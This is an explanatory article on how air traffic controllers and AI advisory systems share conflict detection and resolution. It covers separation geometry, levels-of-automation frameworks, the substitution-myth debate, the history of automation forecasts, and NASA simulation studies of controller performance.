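# Human and Machine Roles in Conflict Detection and Resolution with an AI Advisory System

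## What is conflict detection and resolution, and what does an AI advisory system add?

Conflict detection and resolution means noticing that two vehicles are heading too close together and changing the path of at least one of them in time. Air traffic controllers and ships' bridge officers do this all day. Operators in a nuclear control room have the related task of spotting a developing fault and choosing a response before it gets worse. Software has long helped with detection. Newer systems, some of which use artificial intelligence, also propose responses, which raises the question of how people and machines should share the work and the responsibility for it.

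Most of the research on that question comes from air traffic control, particularly en-route control, which handles aircraft between their departure and arrival areas. One controller, or more often a pair, manages each block of airspace, called a sector. In a pair, the tactical controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart, while the planning controller arranges with neighbouring sectors where and at what height flights will enter and leave.

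### Separation, conflict and loss of separation

Controllers work to fixed minimum distances between aircraft. The usual en-route minima are 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically, which *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives as the standard for British trainees. (A controller's "mile" is the nautical mile, 1.85 kilometres.) Only one of these is required, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if 1,000 feet lie between them, and two aircraft may share a level if they stay 5 miles apart.

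A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical minima at the same time. It need not be a near-collision. Where the horizontal minimum is 5 miles, two jets 4.9 miles apart at the same level have lost separation, though their passengers would probably notice nothing.

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft, on their present plans, will come closer than the minimum separation. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues use this definition in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (2026) for a tool they are developing in a European research project. They add a wider category, the "situation of interest", for pairs that are predicted to pass within 10 miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Controllers typically want to know about such pairs even when the predicted gap is legal, because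 a small error in the prediction could mean that the aircraft come closer than the minimum.

### The closest point of approach

*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the closest point of approach as the most common metric for predicting conflicts in aviation. To find it, software calculates when two aircraft on their present courses will be nearest each other and how far apart they will be at that moment.

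Let r be the position of aircraft A relative to aircraft B now, and v the velocity of A relative to B. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after t minutes is

d(t) = |r + vt|

The square of this distance is a quadratic in t, namely |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|², and it reaches its lowest value at

T = −(r · v) / |v|²

The distance at that moment is D = |r + vT|. A negative T means that the aircraft have already passed and are drawing apart. If D is smaller than the required minimum S, and the aircraft are at the same level, they lose separation at

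t = T − √(S² − D²) / |v|

and regain it the same interval after T.

Suppose that A flies east and B flies north at the same level, each at 8 miles a minute (480 knots, an ordinary speed for a cruising jet). A is 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and B is 44 miles from it. With that point as the origin, A is at (−40, 0) and B is at (0, −44), so r = (−40, 44) and v = (8, −8). Then r · v = −672 and |v|² = 128, so T = 672/128 = 5.25 minutes. At that time A is 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. They lose separation at about 4.9 minutes and regain it about 44 seconds later.

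At the start of this encounter the aircraft are 59 miles apart, and nothing looks urgent. The predicted passing distance is also sensitive to small errors. If a headwind made B 5 per cent slower than forecast, the aircraft would pass 4.35 miles apart instead of 2.8. If B were 10 per cent slower, they would pass almost 6 miles apart and there would be no conflict. Designers allow for such errors by requiring a wider gap the further ahead the system predicts. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, gives the requirement for one planned system as 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead.

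Climbs and descents complicate the calculation. Two aircraft may be within 5 miles of each other laterally during one period and within 1,000 feet vertically during another, but they lose separation only if the two periods overlap. Scale also matters. A height difference of 500 feet is only 0.08 of a mile, so straight-line distance makes a pair separated only by 500 feet of height look far worse than a pair 2.5 miles apart at the same level, although each has half the required minimum. Pérez-Castán and colleagues therefore rescale height before adding it in, so that vertical and lateral distances count in proportion to their minima.

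### Layers of protection

Several layers stand between a conflict and a collision. They differ in how far ahead they look and in who has to act.

| Layer | Typical time horizon | What it provides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to about 15 minutes | A display of the pairs that the software predicts will come too close | Planning or tactical controller |
| The controller's own scan | Continuous | The controller's judgement of the traffic | Tactical controller |
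| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes | An alarm that identifies the pair, normally without a manoeuvre | Tactical controller, at once |
| Collision avoidance in the cockpit (TCAS) | About 40 seconds for a warning, 25 for a command | A command to climb, descend or adjust the vertical speed | Pilots |

Pérez-Castán and colleagues chose the 15-minute look-ahead time and treat it as adjustable. The quality of the trajectory prediction limits how far ahead it is useful to look, because poorer predictions cause more false and missed alerts. The same trade-off limits the short-term alert to about two minutes, since looking further ahead would produce many nuisance alarms.

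TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, works independently of the ground by exchanging radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists its functions in order of urgency. TCAS shows pilots the traffic around them, alerts them if a collision may be imminent and, if necessary, issues a resolution advisory, which tells them which way to move vertically. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. So a machine already chooses the manoeuvre in the last layer, when only seconds remain and the options are a few vertical commands.

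In the example, a medium-term tool with a 15-minute horizon could have shown the conflict almost ten minutes before minute 0. A short-term alert would come at about minute 2.9, with the aircraft 27 miles apart. TCAS might not issue a command, because it guards against collisions and the aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart.

Detecting a conflict earlier also lets the controller resolve it with a smaller manoeuvre. If B turns 5 degrees left at minute zero and holds that heading, it passes behind A with 5.4 miles of separation. The same turn at minute 2.9 leaves only 4.0 miles, and B would need to turn about 10 degrees to stay above the minimum, even if it could turn instantly. But acting early means relying on a less certain prediction, so some manoeuvres will turn out to have been unnecessary.

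### What the controller does

A controller handles each conflict in six steps: scan, detect, judge, choose a manoeuvre, instruct and monitor. In practice the steps overlap, and a controller will be at different steps with different pairs of aircraft.

The controller scans the radar display and flight data and detects that A and B, two aircraft at the same level, are converging. The controller then judges whether they will pass too close, or close enough to need action anyway. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes three basic ways to resolve a conflict: send an aircraft on a new heading or to a different waypoint, assign it a different level, or change its speed. The controller can combine these across several aircraft. The controller gives the instruction by radio or data link, then checks that the aircraft complies and that the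 gap opens as expected.

The choice depends on more than the geometry of the two aircraft. B has to leave the sector at the place and level agreed with the next sector, and a turn that clears A may put B in the way of a third aircraft. According to Carvell and colleagues, trainees at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, learn to keep to the minima and also to leave aircraft in a state where separation would hold even if the controller issued no further instruction. If one aircraft has to climb towards the level of another that is crossing its path, a clearance to stop 1,000 feet below the other meets this test. Clearing it to climb straight through, with the intention of turning one of them later, fails the test because separation then depends on the controller remembering the turn.

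In human-factors research, situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Here it means knowing that A and B are there, are converging at the same level, and will be less than 3 miles apart in five minutes. Workload is how much attention and time the operator's tasks demand, relative to how much the operator has available. A and B are easy to deal with in a quiet sector, but harder when four other pairs need watching and a pilot is asking for a route around a storm.

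### From detection aids to advisories

A detection aid takes over the second step and part of the third. It marks A and B on the display, perhaps with the predicted separation of 2.8 miles beside them, and leaves the controller to work out how to resolve the conflict. An advisory system goes on to the fourth step and proposes a specific manoeuvre, such as turning B 10 degrees left at minute zero, which would take it 8 miles behind A.

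Some tools fall between the two. With a "what-if" function, the controller tries out an instruction on the screen, and the software checks it for conflicts before the controller gives it to the pilot. A "what-else" function shows the available alternatives. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, trials of these functions alongside medium-term detection improved controllers' situation awareness, and the what-else tool was especially important in dense traffic. (SESAR is the European Union's air traffic research programme.) But the trials tested the functions as part of a larger set of tools, so they provide little evidence of the effect of any one of them.

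Carvell and colleagues stated in January 2026 that no system in use automates the controller's decisions. Existing tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths, "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". Similarly, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, controllers' aids are limited to detecting conflicts at the organisation's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-western Germany.

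Carvell and colleagues' statement now seems slightly too strong. Zou and colleagues report that Maastricht developed and introduced a display called LORD, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, in 2024 to support conflict resolution. It builds on a diagram that marks the headings and speeds that would lead an aircraft into conflict, so the controller can see which ones remain open. This does help with the fourth step, but a display of this type does not choose a manoeuvre. The statement still appears to hold if it is read more narrowly, to mean that no tool in use tells the controller what to do. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports a larger and more recent deployment, the extension of the US Federal Aviation Administration's SMART tool to all 22 American en-route centres. That does not change the narrower reading, because SMART recommends schedules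 to relieve congestion and leaves separation to controllers.

Maastricht plans to go further with ARGOS, a system that would show the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and in some conditions, such as night traffic, carry them out itself. Carvell and colleagues describe it as the closest anyone has come to automating the decision, but it is a prototype and not yet in operation. Plans in this field have a poor record. According to the 2025 survey, an American government committee proposed in 1969 that highly automated systems, with machines doing roughly three-quarters or more of the tasks, should be running between 1995 and 2020.

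### How a system arrives at an advisory

The oldest method is to write down what experts do. Rule-based expert systems for resolving conflicts date from the 1980s. A rule might be that when two aircraft cross at the same level, the one due second at the crossing turns to pass behind the first. A modern example is Hawk, one of two experimental agents that Carvell and colleagues put through an adapted version of the trainee controllers' assessment. Its developers drew its rules from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. A decision tree applies one set of rules to keep aircraft safe and resolve conflicts, and another to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. The proposals of a system like this are easy to explain, but it has difficulty with traffic that the rule-writers did not foresee.

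Optimisation searches for the solution that scores best on a chosen measure of quality. Falcon, the other agent, represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust them repeatedly in search of safe, efficient plans that meet the required exit conditions. Zou and colleagues instead search a grid of possible turning points. The fastest version of their algorithm found a path in 3.2 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, quick enough for a controller to try out ideas without waiting. The solution depends heavily on what the measure leaves out. An optimiser that counts only delay will tend to bring B past A at barely more than 5 miles, because a wider detour takes longer, and that leaves almost no margin for a wind that differs from the forecast. For similar reasons, Zou and colleagues examine an extension that trades delay against extra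 separation.

A third approach is to imitate controllers. In supervised learning, developers train a model on many recorded traffic situations and what the controller did in each, so that it learns to predict the controller's choice in a new one. The news site Unmanned Airspace describes a SESAR simulation in which eight experienced controllers worked with conflict detection alone, with advisories from a system trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advisories based on expert judgement. The article gave no results. Imitation should produce proposals that look familiar, but the model also inherits the gaps in its examples. The 2025 survey notes that demonstrations from human drivers may never cover rare, critical situations, such as how to recover from a mistake. Recordings of controllers may have the same gap, because controllers are good at preventing the situations in which an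 advisory would matter most.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded decisions, because the system practises in a simulator and learns from a score. The developers describe the task by a set of states S (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), a set of actions A (the available instructions), the probabilities P that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward R. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. It may find solutions that no controller would have thought of, which is both an advantage and a problem. The survey lists reward design as one of the main challenges. For instance, a heavy penalty for losing separation and a light one for issuing instructions could teach the system to turn aircraft constantly.

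A separate program can check a proposed manoeuvre, whichever method generated it. The agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, Layton and colleagues, 2026) runs every candidate instruction through a simulation of the uncertain future before it acts. The tool by Pérez-Castán and colleagues uses a simpler check. Its resolution module follows a hierarchy of decisions modelled on an expert controller's to generate candidate manoeuvres for either aircraft, then sends them back to the detection module to check for remaining conflicts and new ones with other traffic. Because people take time to read and respond, the tool tests each manoeuvre as if it began immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as conflict-free only if all three versions stay clear. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the tool calculates again. Neither module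 uses AI techniques, although both serve a larger AI assistant, so an AI advisory system does not always use AI to find the manoeuvre.

Such a check can establish that a manoeuvre avoids conflicts, provided that the trajectory predictions are right, but not that the controller would want it or that the system knew everything the controller knows, such as a request a pilot has just made. The controller no longer has to search for a solution but still has to evaluate one, in this design within half a minute, so the effect on workload is hard to predict. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that the advisory simplifies the task "if workload conditions allow the controller to assess it". That condition is least likely to hold at the busiest moments, when help would be most welcome.

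A controller who accepts proposals without working through them may save effort but lose situation awareness or skill. An operator is "out of the loop" when either has faded because a machine has been doing the task. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that designs that restrict controllers to rare interventions erode the skills they need for novel events. It expects this loss wherever tools take over managing conflicts without keeping controllers engaged in monitoring and setting the strategy.

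## By what schemes is work divided between people and machines?

Function allocation means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Research on it began with air traffic control in 1951, and many schemes have followed. They divide the work differently for A and B, the two jets in the earlier example, which will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over five minutes unless one turns.

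### Fitts's list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned a research programme for the American board that was developing navigation and traffic control equipment. The ten psychologists wanted a general way to divide responsibility between "men and machines". Most people who cite the report cite one page of it, a list of eleven statements that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint and defend in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

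Six of the statements cover what people did better than machines: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant fact, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, as in calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to the operator.

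For A and B, this scheme gives the machine the scanning and detecting. Twenty aircraft in a sector make 190 pairs, and checking each pair for its closest point of approach is repetitive calculation. The controller still chooses the manoeuvre, because that means weighing the handover to the next sector and the third aircraft nearby. Monitoring goes to the machine. The report calls people "extremely poor monitors of machines" and says machines should carry the main responsibility for monitoring, an opinion that the chairman of the committee behind the report singled out as one readers might dispute. The controller would therefore choose B's turn and the software would check that B made it, whereas in most advisory systems the software chooses the manoeuvre and the controller checks it.

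The authors considered more than whether people or machines perform better. They wanted operators to have active tasks to keep them alert and practised. They doubted that a person could take over from a failed machine without already having understood the traffic for some time, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose skill in manual flying. They set out four possible roles for the operator: none, under fully automatic control; monitoring an automatic system; performing the critical functions in a semi-automatic system; and primary control, with good data and displays.

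The entries in the list have become outdated faster than this reasoning. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do. A system trained on thousands of recorded controllers' decisions now does that kind of reasoning, so choosing a manoeuvre is no longer so clearly a human task. If machines improve at every item, a literal reading of the list eventually gives them the whole job. Critics made a similar point decades ago, arguing that a machine can do any task someone can describe exactly, which leaves the operator with whatever nobody has managed to describe. Fitts saw the problem too, and in 1962 he called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

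### Ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, offered a graded alternative in 1978. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) prints a later version by Sheridan, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It shows all the possible actions.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.
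6. It carries out the suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts and then always informs the operator.
8. It acts and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the operator only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the operator.

A display of every heading that keeps B clear of A would be at level 2, and an advisory to turn B 10 degrees left would be at level 4. One product can span several levels. ARGOS, the system planned at Maastricht, would work at levels 2 and 4, and higher when it carries out its own solutions.

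Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the controller is too busy to respond. Suppose the system proposes the turn while the controller is helping another flight around a storm. At level 5 the turn needs the controller's approval, so A and B continue towards a separation of 2.8 miles. At level 6 B turns even though the controller hasn't responded. Level 6 is the better choice if the main danger is that nobody attends to a conflict, and level 5 is better if the main danger is an unchecked bad manoeuvre.

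A single scale also mixes up how much a machine does by itself with whether anyone can overrule it. The 1997 volume follows the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods in calling the first autonomy and the second authority. The flight protection systems on the Airbus A320 and Boeing 777 both act by themselves, but only the Airbus system has final authority. The A320's computers keep the aircraft within set flight limits, and the pilots can exceed those limits only by switching some of the computers off. The 777 has similar protection, but its crew can override it.

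The scale also has no good place for a detection aid. Such a tool proposes no action, so it belongs at level 1 with a bare radar screen, even though it checks 190 pairs of aircraft for the controller.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed that gap in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and giving each stage its own level of automation. For A and B, the first stage is collecting positions, speeds and flight plans. The second is working out that the aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart, the third is choosing a turn for B, and the fourth is sending the instruction. In this model, a detection aid has a high level of automation in the first two stages and a low level in the others. The European Union's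 aviation safety agency, EASA, has since defined classes of AI that also depend on how far the system goes beyond assisting a person.

To choose the levels, designers first ask how a proposed setting would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skill, and whether it would encourage complacency, meaning that the operator stops checking a machine that is usually right. They then ask how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, adjust the levels, and repeat the process. The model doesn't specify how to weigh these criteria against each other. For example, an advisory might save the controller some effort over A and B but leave a vaguer picture of the surrounding traffic. Judging whether that trade is worth making takes experiments, such as those that a later meta-analysis pooled to compare stages and levels.

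The US National Research Council had already applied much the same approach to air traffic control through a panel whose 1998 report lists Wickens as first editor. The panel used three dimensions, combining the acquisition and analysis of information into one. It measured the automation of decisions by how far the machine restricts the controller's choices, and it treated action as either manual or automated.

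The panel recommended reliable, high-level automation of information, and it considered decision aids for resolving conflicts especially important in the near future. For decisions, it recommended high levels of automation only where uncertainty and risk are low. Elsewhere, the machine should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. The panel allowed designs to exceed this limit only if they prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, and let controllers recover from a failure.

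On action, the panel advised that manual or spoken execution matters most when the machine has narrowed the choice to a single option, because giving the instruction personally encourages the controller to review it. This argument is plausible, but the panel offered no experimental result to support it, and a tired controller can surely read out "turn left ten degrees" without thinking about it.

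Applied to A and B, the advice is for software to find the conflict and suggest the turn, and for the controller to accept or reject it and speak to B's pilot. But it is unclear how much uncertainty and risk the task carries. In a quiet sector, a poor turn at minute 0 leaves time for another, but three minutes later it may not. The panel's limit applies to tasks, while the risk of this task changes by the minute. The panel's partial answer was adaptable automation, in which controllers adjust the degree of automation to their needs and workload. It recommended considering this wherever designers introduce high levels of decision automation. Flight-based allocation also deals with uneven risk, by giving the machine the simple flights and the controller the rest.

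Two of the panel's other views are hard to reconcile. It recommended that recovery from a failure should not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. But in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, it also expected that controllers who come to rely on good advisories may lose skill in resolving conflicts, which they would need if the advisory system failed. The panel's remedy was recurrent training, which would have to replace practice that controllers now get every working hour.

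### Five ways to handle A and B

The table applies the schemes to the steps of the controller's task. The last column gives the level on Sheridan's scale.

| Allocation | Detect | Judge | Choose | Instruct | Monitor | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | Software and controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | 1 |
| Shortlist | Software and controller | Software predicts the gap; controller decides whether to act | Software offers a few clear manoeuvres; controller picks one | Controller | Controller | 3 |
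| One advisory, spoken | Software and controller | As above | Software proposes B 10 degrees left; controller accepts or rejects | Controller, by radio | Controller, with a software check | 4 |
| One advisory, sent on approval | Software and controller | As above | As above | Software, by data link, once the controller approves | Controller, with a software check | 5 |
| Execution unless vetoed | Software | Software | Software; controller can veto | Software, by data link, when the time runs out | Software, with the controller watching | 6 |

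The third row is closest to what the 1998 panel wanted. The entries under "Monitor" are design choices, because Sheridan's scale covers choosing, acting and informing but doesn't specify who checks that B has turned.

The time left also limits which rows are usable. Suppose that the fifth row gives the controller 30 seconds to object. At minute 0, the wait only reduces the distance at which the 10-degree turn takes B past A from 8 miles to 7.5. At minute 2.9, when a short-term alert would sound, an immediate turn of the same size gives 5.1 miles, but a turn after the 30-second wait gives 4.6, which is a loss of separation. The system would then have to propose a sharper turn, shorten the wait or leave the matter to the controller.

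### The substitution myth

The table assumes that a task stays the same when it passes from a person to a machine. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), calling it the substitution myth, a term that Sarter and colleagues had introduced in 1997. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list. De Winter and Dodou quote Dekker and Woods's objection to the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". Dekker later added that exploiting a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it, often unexpected ones, rather than simply replacing a human weakness.

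The third row illustrates their point. An advisory creates new tasks, such as working out why it turns B and not A, and responding before it expires. None of these has its own column in the table. Scanning for conflicts also teaches the controller where all the other aircraft are. Nobody listed this benefit as a task, but the controller may lose it when a machine takes over the scan. The number of steps given to the machine is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains.

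Dekker and Woods advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and ask instead how to make automated systems good team players. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who work on teams of people and robots, developed a related alternative in *Coactive Design* (2014). They object that a level of automation describes how much the machine does alone but not how much the partners depend on each other. Their method starts with this interdependence by having designers ask, for each part of a job, who can do it, who could help, and what the two must exchange for the help to work. Each partner should be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it.

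Suppose two advisory systems both score level 4 on the scale. The first displays only "B left 10 degrees". The second also shows the wind that its prediction assumes, and if the controller enters that B's pilot has asked to go right around a storm, it looks for a turn for A instead. This difference could easily matter more to a controller deciding whether to accept the proposal than the difference between levels 4 and 5.

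### What the defenders reply

de Winter and Dodou accept that theories of complementarity give designers a broad view of what to consider. Their complaint is that such theories do not say whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong. They cite Gavan Lintern's reply to Dekker and his colleagues, that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation, and Sheridan's remark that no one has yet worked out what human-machine "cooperation" means in useful terms. This has some force. Something or someone has to send B's pilot the instruction, and the people who build the system must write down which. The complaint is weaker against Johnson and Bradshaw's method, which does record who can perform each part of the job, but even there the designer still has to pick one arrangement from several workable ones.

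They defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory that explains allocations designers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide to engineering decisions. The list describes those allocations well, since machines have generally taken the routine tasks and people have kept diagnosis, planning and decisions. But they also cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants to be the most widely used allocation technique among practitioners. Designers who follow the list will build systems that fit it, so the good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if designers had not known the list.

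Their defense of the 1951 report as a whole is stronger. The report already discussed the loss of skill, the difficulty of taking over from a failed machine and the changing nature of the operator's work. Critics who accuse Fitts of treating people and machines as interchangeable parts are mostly objecting to one page of it.

### Forecasts and what happened

Official planners were more confident than the psychologists. The American committee of 1969 wanted most tasks automated by 2020 at the latest. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, Hunt and Zellweger projected in 1987 that computers would handle many planning and control tasks by 1995. After that, computers would write routine clearances and transmit them directly to the aircraft, while controllers supervised and dealt with exceptions.

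The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a programme called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA). Its most ambitious phase, AERA 3, would have ended the job of the human sector controller and moved people into supervising the automation, according to Nelson (2024), who worked on the programme as an engineer at the MITRE Corporation. IFATCA's *Back To The Future* dates the launch of AERA 3 to 1981, after President Reagan had dismissed more than 11,000 controllers following a strike. Nelson's *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* quotes the FAA's 1985 plan, which had the first AERA software operating in 1993 and the second and third phases in place by 2000.

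In 1994 Congress cancelled the computer system on which AERA depended. AERA had aimed beyond the last row of the table, but by 2011 the only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in use was a version of the flight plan probe, a detection aid that looks ahead for conflicts between planned routes.

Machines took over many tasks in those years. Before the 1970s, controllers identified aircraft on the radar screen by placing plastic markers beside them. By 1998, the National Research Council panel described sensing, computing and displaying aircraft positions as highly automated, while controllers still did most of the conflict resolution. The panel found that high automation had so far been largely limited to less complex tasks, as de Winter and Dodou would expect. People also stop thinking of such changes as automation. The National Research Council's 1997 volume gives the example of a car's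 electric starter, which replaced the hand crank. The share of tasks that machines have taken over therefore depends on whether the count includes things like radar tracking, but the forecasts about conflict resolution were wrong either way.

They may have been wrong for reasons that had little to do with what machines could do. Nelson's account is mainly about money. His team found that the system would give airspace users more efficient routes but would not cut the FAA's own costs. In 1987 the team also predicted a much higher price than the FAA's estimate, and he recalls that the official figure had risen almost to that level by the time of the cancellation. Nelson opposed the cancellation, and he says that those involved still disagree about what went wrong. But nobody tested in operation whether AERA 3 could keep aircraft apart, so its failure is weak evidence about the abilities of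 machines, then or now. It is better evidence that large air traffic control programmes run late and over budget.

The oldest forecast, by Fitts and colleagues, has held up best. They thought it likely that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come", and they gave no date.

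## What happens to the controller when the machine does the detecting?

Detection is an attractive step to automate because it suits software and people find it hard. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025), an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, calls it arguably the most complex part of the controller's job. But if the critics of the substitution myth are right, a controller who leaves the scan to software loses some of the traffic picture that scanning gives, and has to build that part after the alert. Several experiments have tried to measure this loss.

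### The blank radar screen

NASA ran the most direct test, the Human-Automation Conflict Resolution study, in May 2015. The study covered five ways of dividing the work between controller and machine, and *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, compares two of them. Eight retired en-route controllers, with about 25 years' experience on average, each worked a simulated high-altitude sector alone. Traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, the present-day level, or 22.

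In one arrangement, the controllers did everything, much as they do today, and pressed a key whenever they judged that two aircraft were in conflict. In the other, the radar display stayed blank until the software predicted a conflict. Then all the traffic appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller decided what to do and gave the instruction. Once the software predicted no more conflicts, the screen went blank again.

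The researchers timed each case from detection to the controller's instruction. The table gives the share of cases in which the instruction came within 30 seconds.

| | Software detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 49% | 59% |
| Present-day traffic | 46% | 56% |
| Traffic 20 per cent heavier | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

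In every comparison, controllers gave a quick instruction more often when they had found the conflict themselves, and the difference was largest in heavier traffic. The last row deserves less weight because most of its conflicts involved two aircraft in level flight.

When the software did the detecting, the controllers mostly resolved a conflict soon after it appeared, a pattern Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix". They issued very few instructions in the last 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. When the controllers did the detecting, they issued many instructions that late, perhaps partly because they found some conflicts later than the software did. But screen recordings also showed them fitting each resolution into a larger plan, and sometimes delaying an instruction so that a later series of instructions would work better.

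Waiting like this is not necessarily careless. If the controller in the earlier example waits until 200 seconds before A and B lose separation, B has to turn about 7 degrees instead of 5 to pass at the same distance of 5.4 miles. During the extra minute and a half, the conflict may disappear, or the controller may find a single instruction that solves two problems.

Mercer and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measure. Controllers normally keep moving the aircraft labels so they stay readable. They couldn't do this while the screen was blank, so the labels sometimes overlapped when the traffic reappeared, and separating them may have taken up some of the 30 seconds. Response timing also started differently in the two arrangements. The software logged its detections automatically, while a controller could forget to press the key immediately, which would make the response look faster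 than it was. Even a prompt keypress probably gave controllers a head start, because they had already studied the pair before deciding it was a conflict. These two effects could plausibly account for much of a ten-point gap.

The researchers used the blank screen to separate two tasks that normally run together, not as a design for real operations. They also withheld tools that might have helped the controllers catch up, such as a display for trying out a manoeuvre. Besides removing the task of detecting, the blank screen hid all the traffic between conflicts. An ordinary detection aid leaves the traffic on display, so its effect on awareness should be smaller if the controller keeps looking.

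### Longer runs and a smaller gap

The figures above combine 20-minute and hour-long runs. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues found almost no overall gap in the hour-long runs alone. Controllers responded within 30 seconds in 51 per cent of cases when the software detected the conflict and 53 per cent when they detected it themselves. In heavier traffic the figures were 49 and 59 per cent, but in present-day traffic the figure was one point higher with software detection. The short runs must therefore account for most of the original difference.

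Over all the runs, controllers took slightly less time on average when the software detected conflicts, at 48 seconds against 57 in present-day traffic and 46 against 49 in heavier traffic. In the hour-long runs, the averages were 45 seconds and 68. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the last came close. The averages can contradict the 30-second shares because response times varied much more when controllers did their own detecting. They responded quickly more often, but they gave some instructions very late, and the recordings suggest that at least some of those delays were deliberate. Mercer and colleagues suggest fatigue from doing both tasks for an hour as another reason.

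During the hour-long runs, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes and then answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic to measure their situation awareness. Workload was clearly lower when the software detected conflicts, at 1.7 against 2.5 in present-day traffic and 2.1 against 3.1 in heavier traffic. This would be expected, since the controllers had nothing to look at for part of the time. They answered between 70 and 78 per cent of the questions correctly in all conditions, with no significant difference between the arrangements. Correct answers took about a second longer when the software detected conflicts (7.1 seconds against 6.1), but the researchers consider this difference of limited meaning.

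The display's design also weakens the evidence on strategy. If a controller turned an aircraft off its route to resolve a conflict, the software stopped predicting the conflict and the screen went blank while the aircraft was still flying away from its route. The controller could switch the display back on by hand to guide the aircraft back, but a few participants found this cumbersome. The researchers suspect that it pushed controllers towards simpler instructions, such as a change of level, which need no second step. The blank screen may therefore explain some of the "see and fix" behaviour.

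There is fairly good evidence that controllers resolve conflicts differently when they have not searched for them, but weak evidence that they resolve them more slowly. Neither paper compares the number of losses of separation under human and machine detection, so the study provides little evidence about safety.

### When the controller keeps only the search

Two months earlier, the same laboratory had run a companion study with roughly the reverse design, which Edwards, Homola and colleagues reported in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*. Eight former controllers always did the detecting, and the researchers varied how much of the remaining work the automation did. In the most automated condition, the controllers only looked for conflicts. In the others, they also handled routine tasks (accepting aircraft from neighbouring sectors and passing them on), decisions (answering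 pilots' requests and coordinating with neighbours), or both. Each run lasted an hour, with about 20 per cent more traffic than the present-day peak.

| Controller's tasks | Workload (1 to 5) | Time to detect a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 3.09 | 340 seconds, the slowest |
| Detection and routine tasks | 3.46 | 282 seconds, the fastest |
| Detection and decisions | 3.39 | Between the two |
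| All three | 3.71 | Second fastest |

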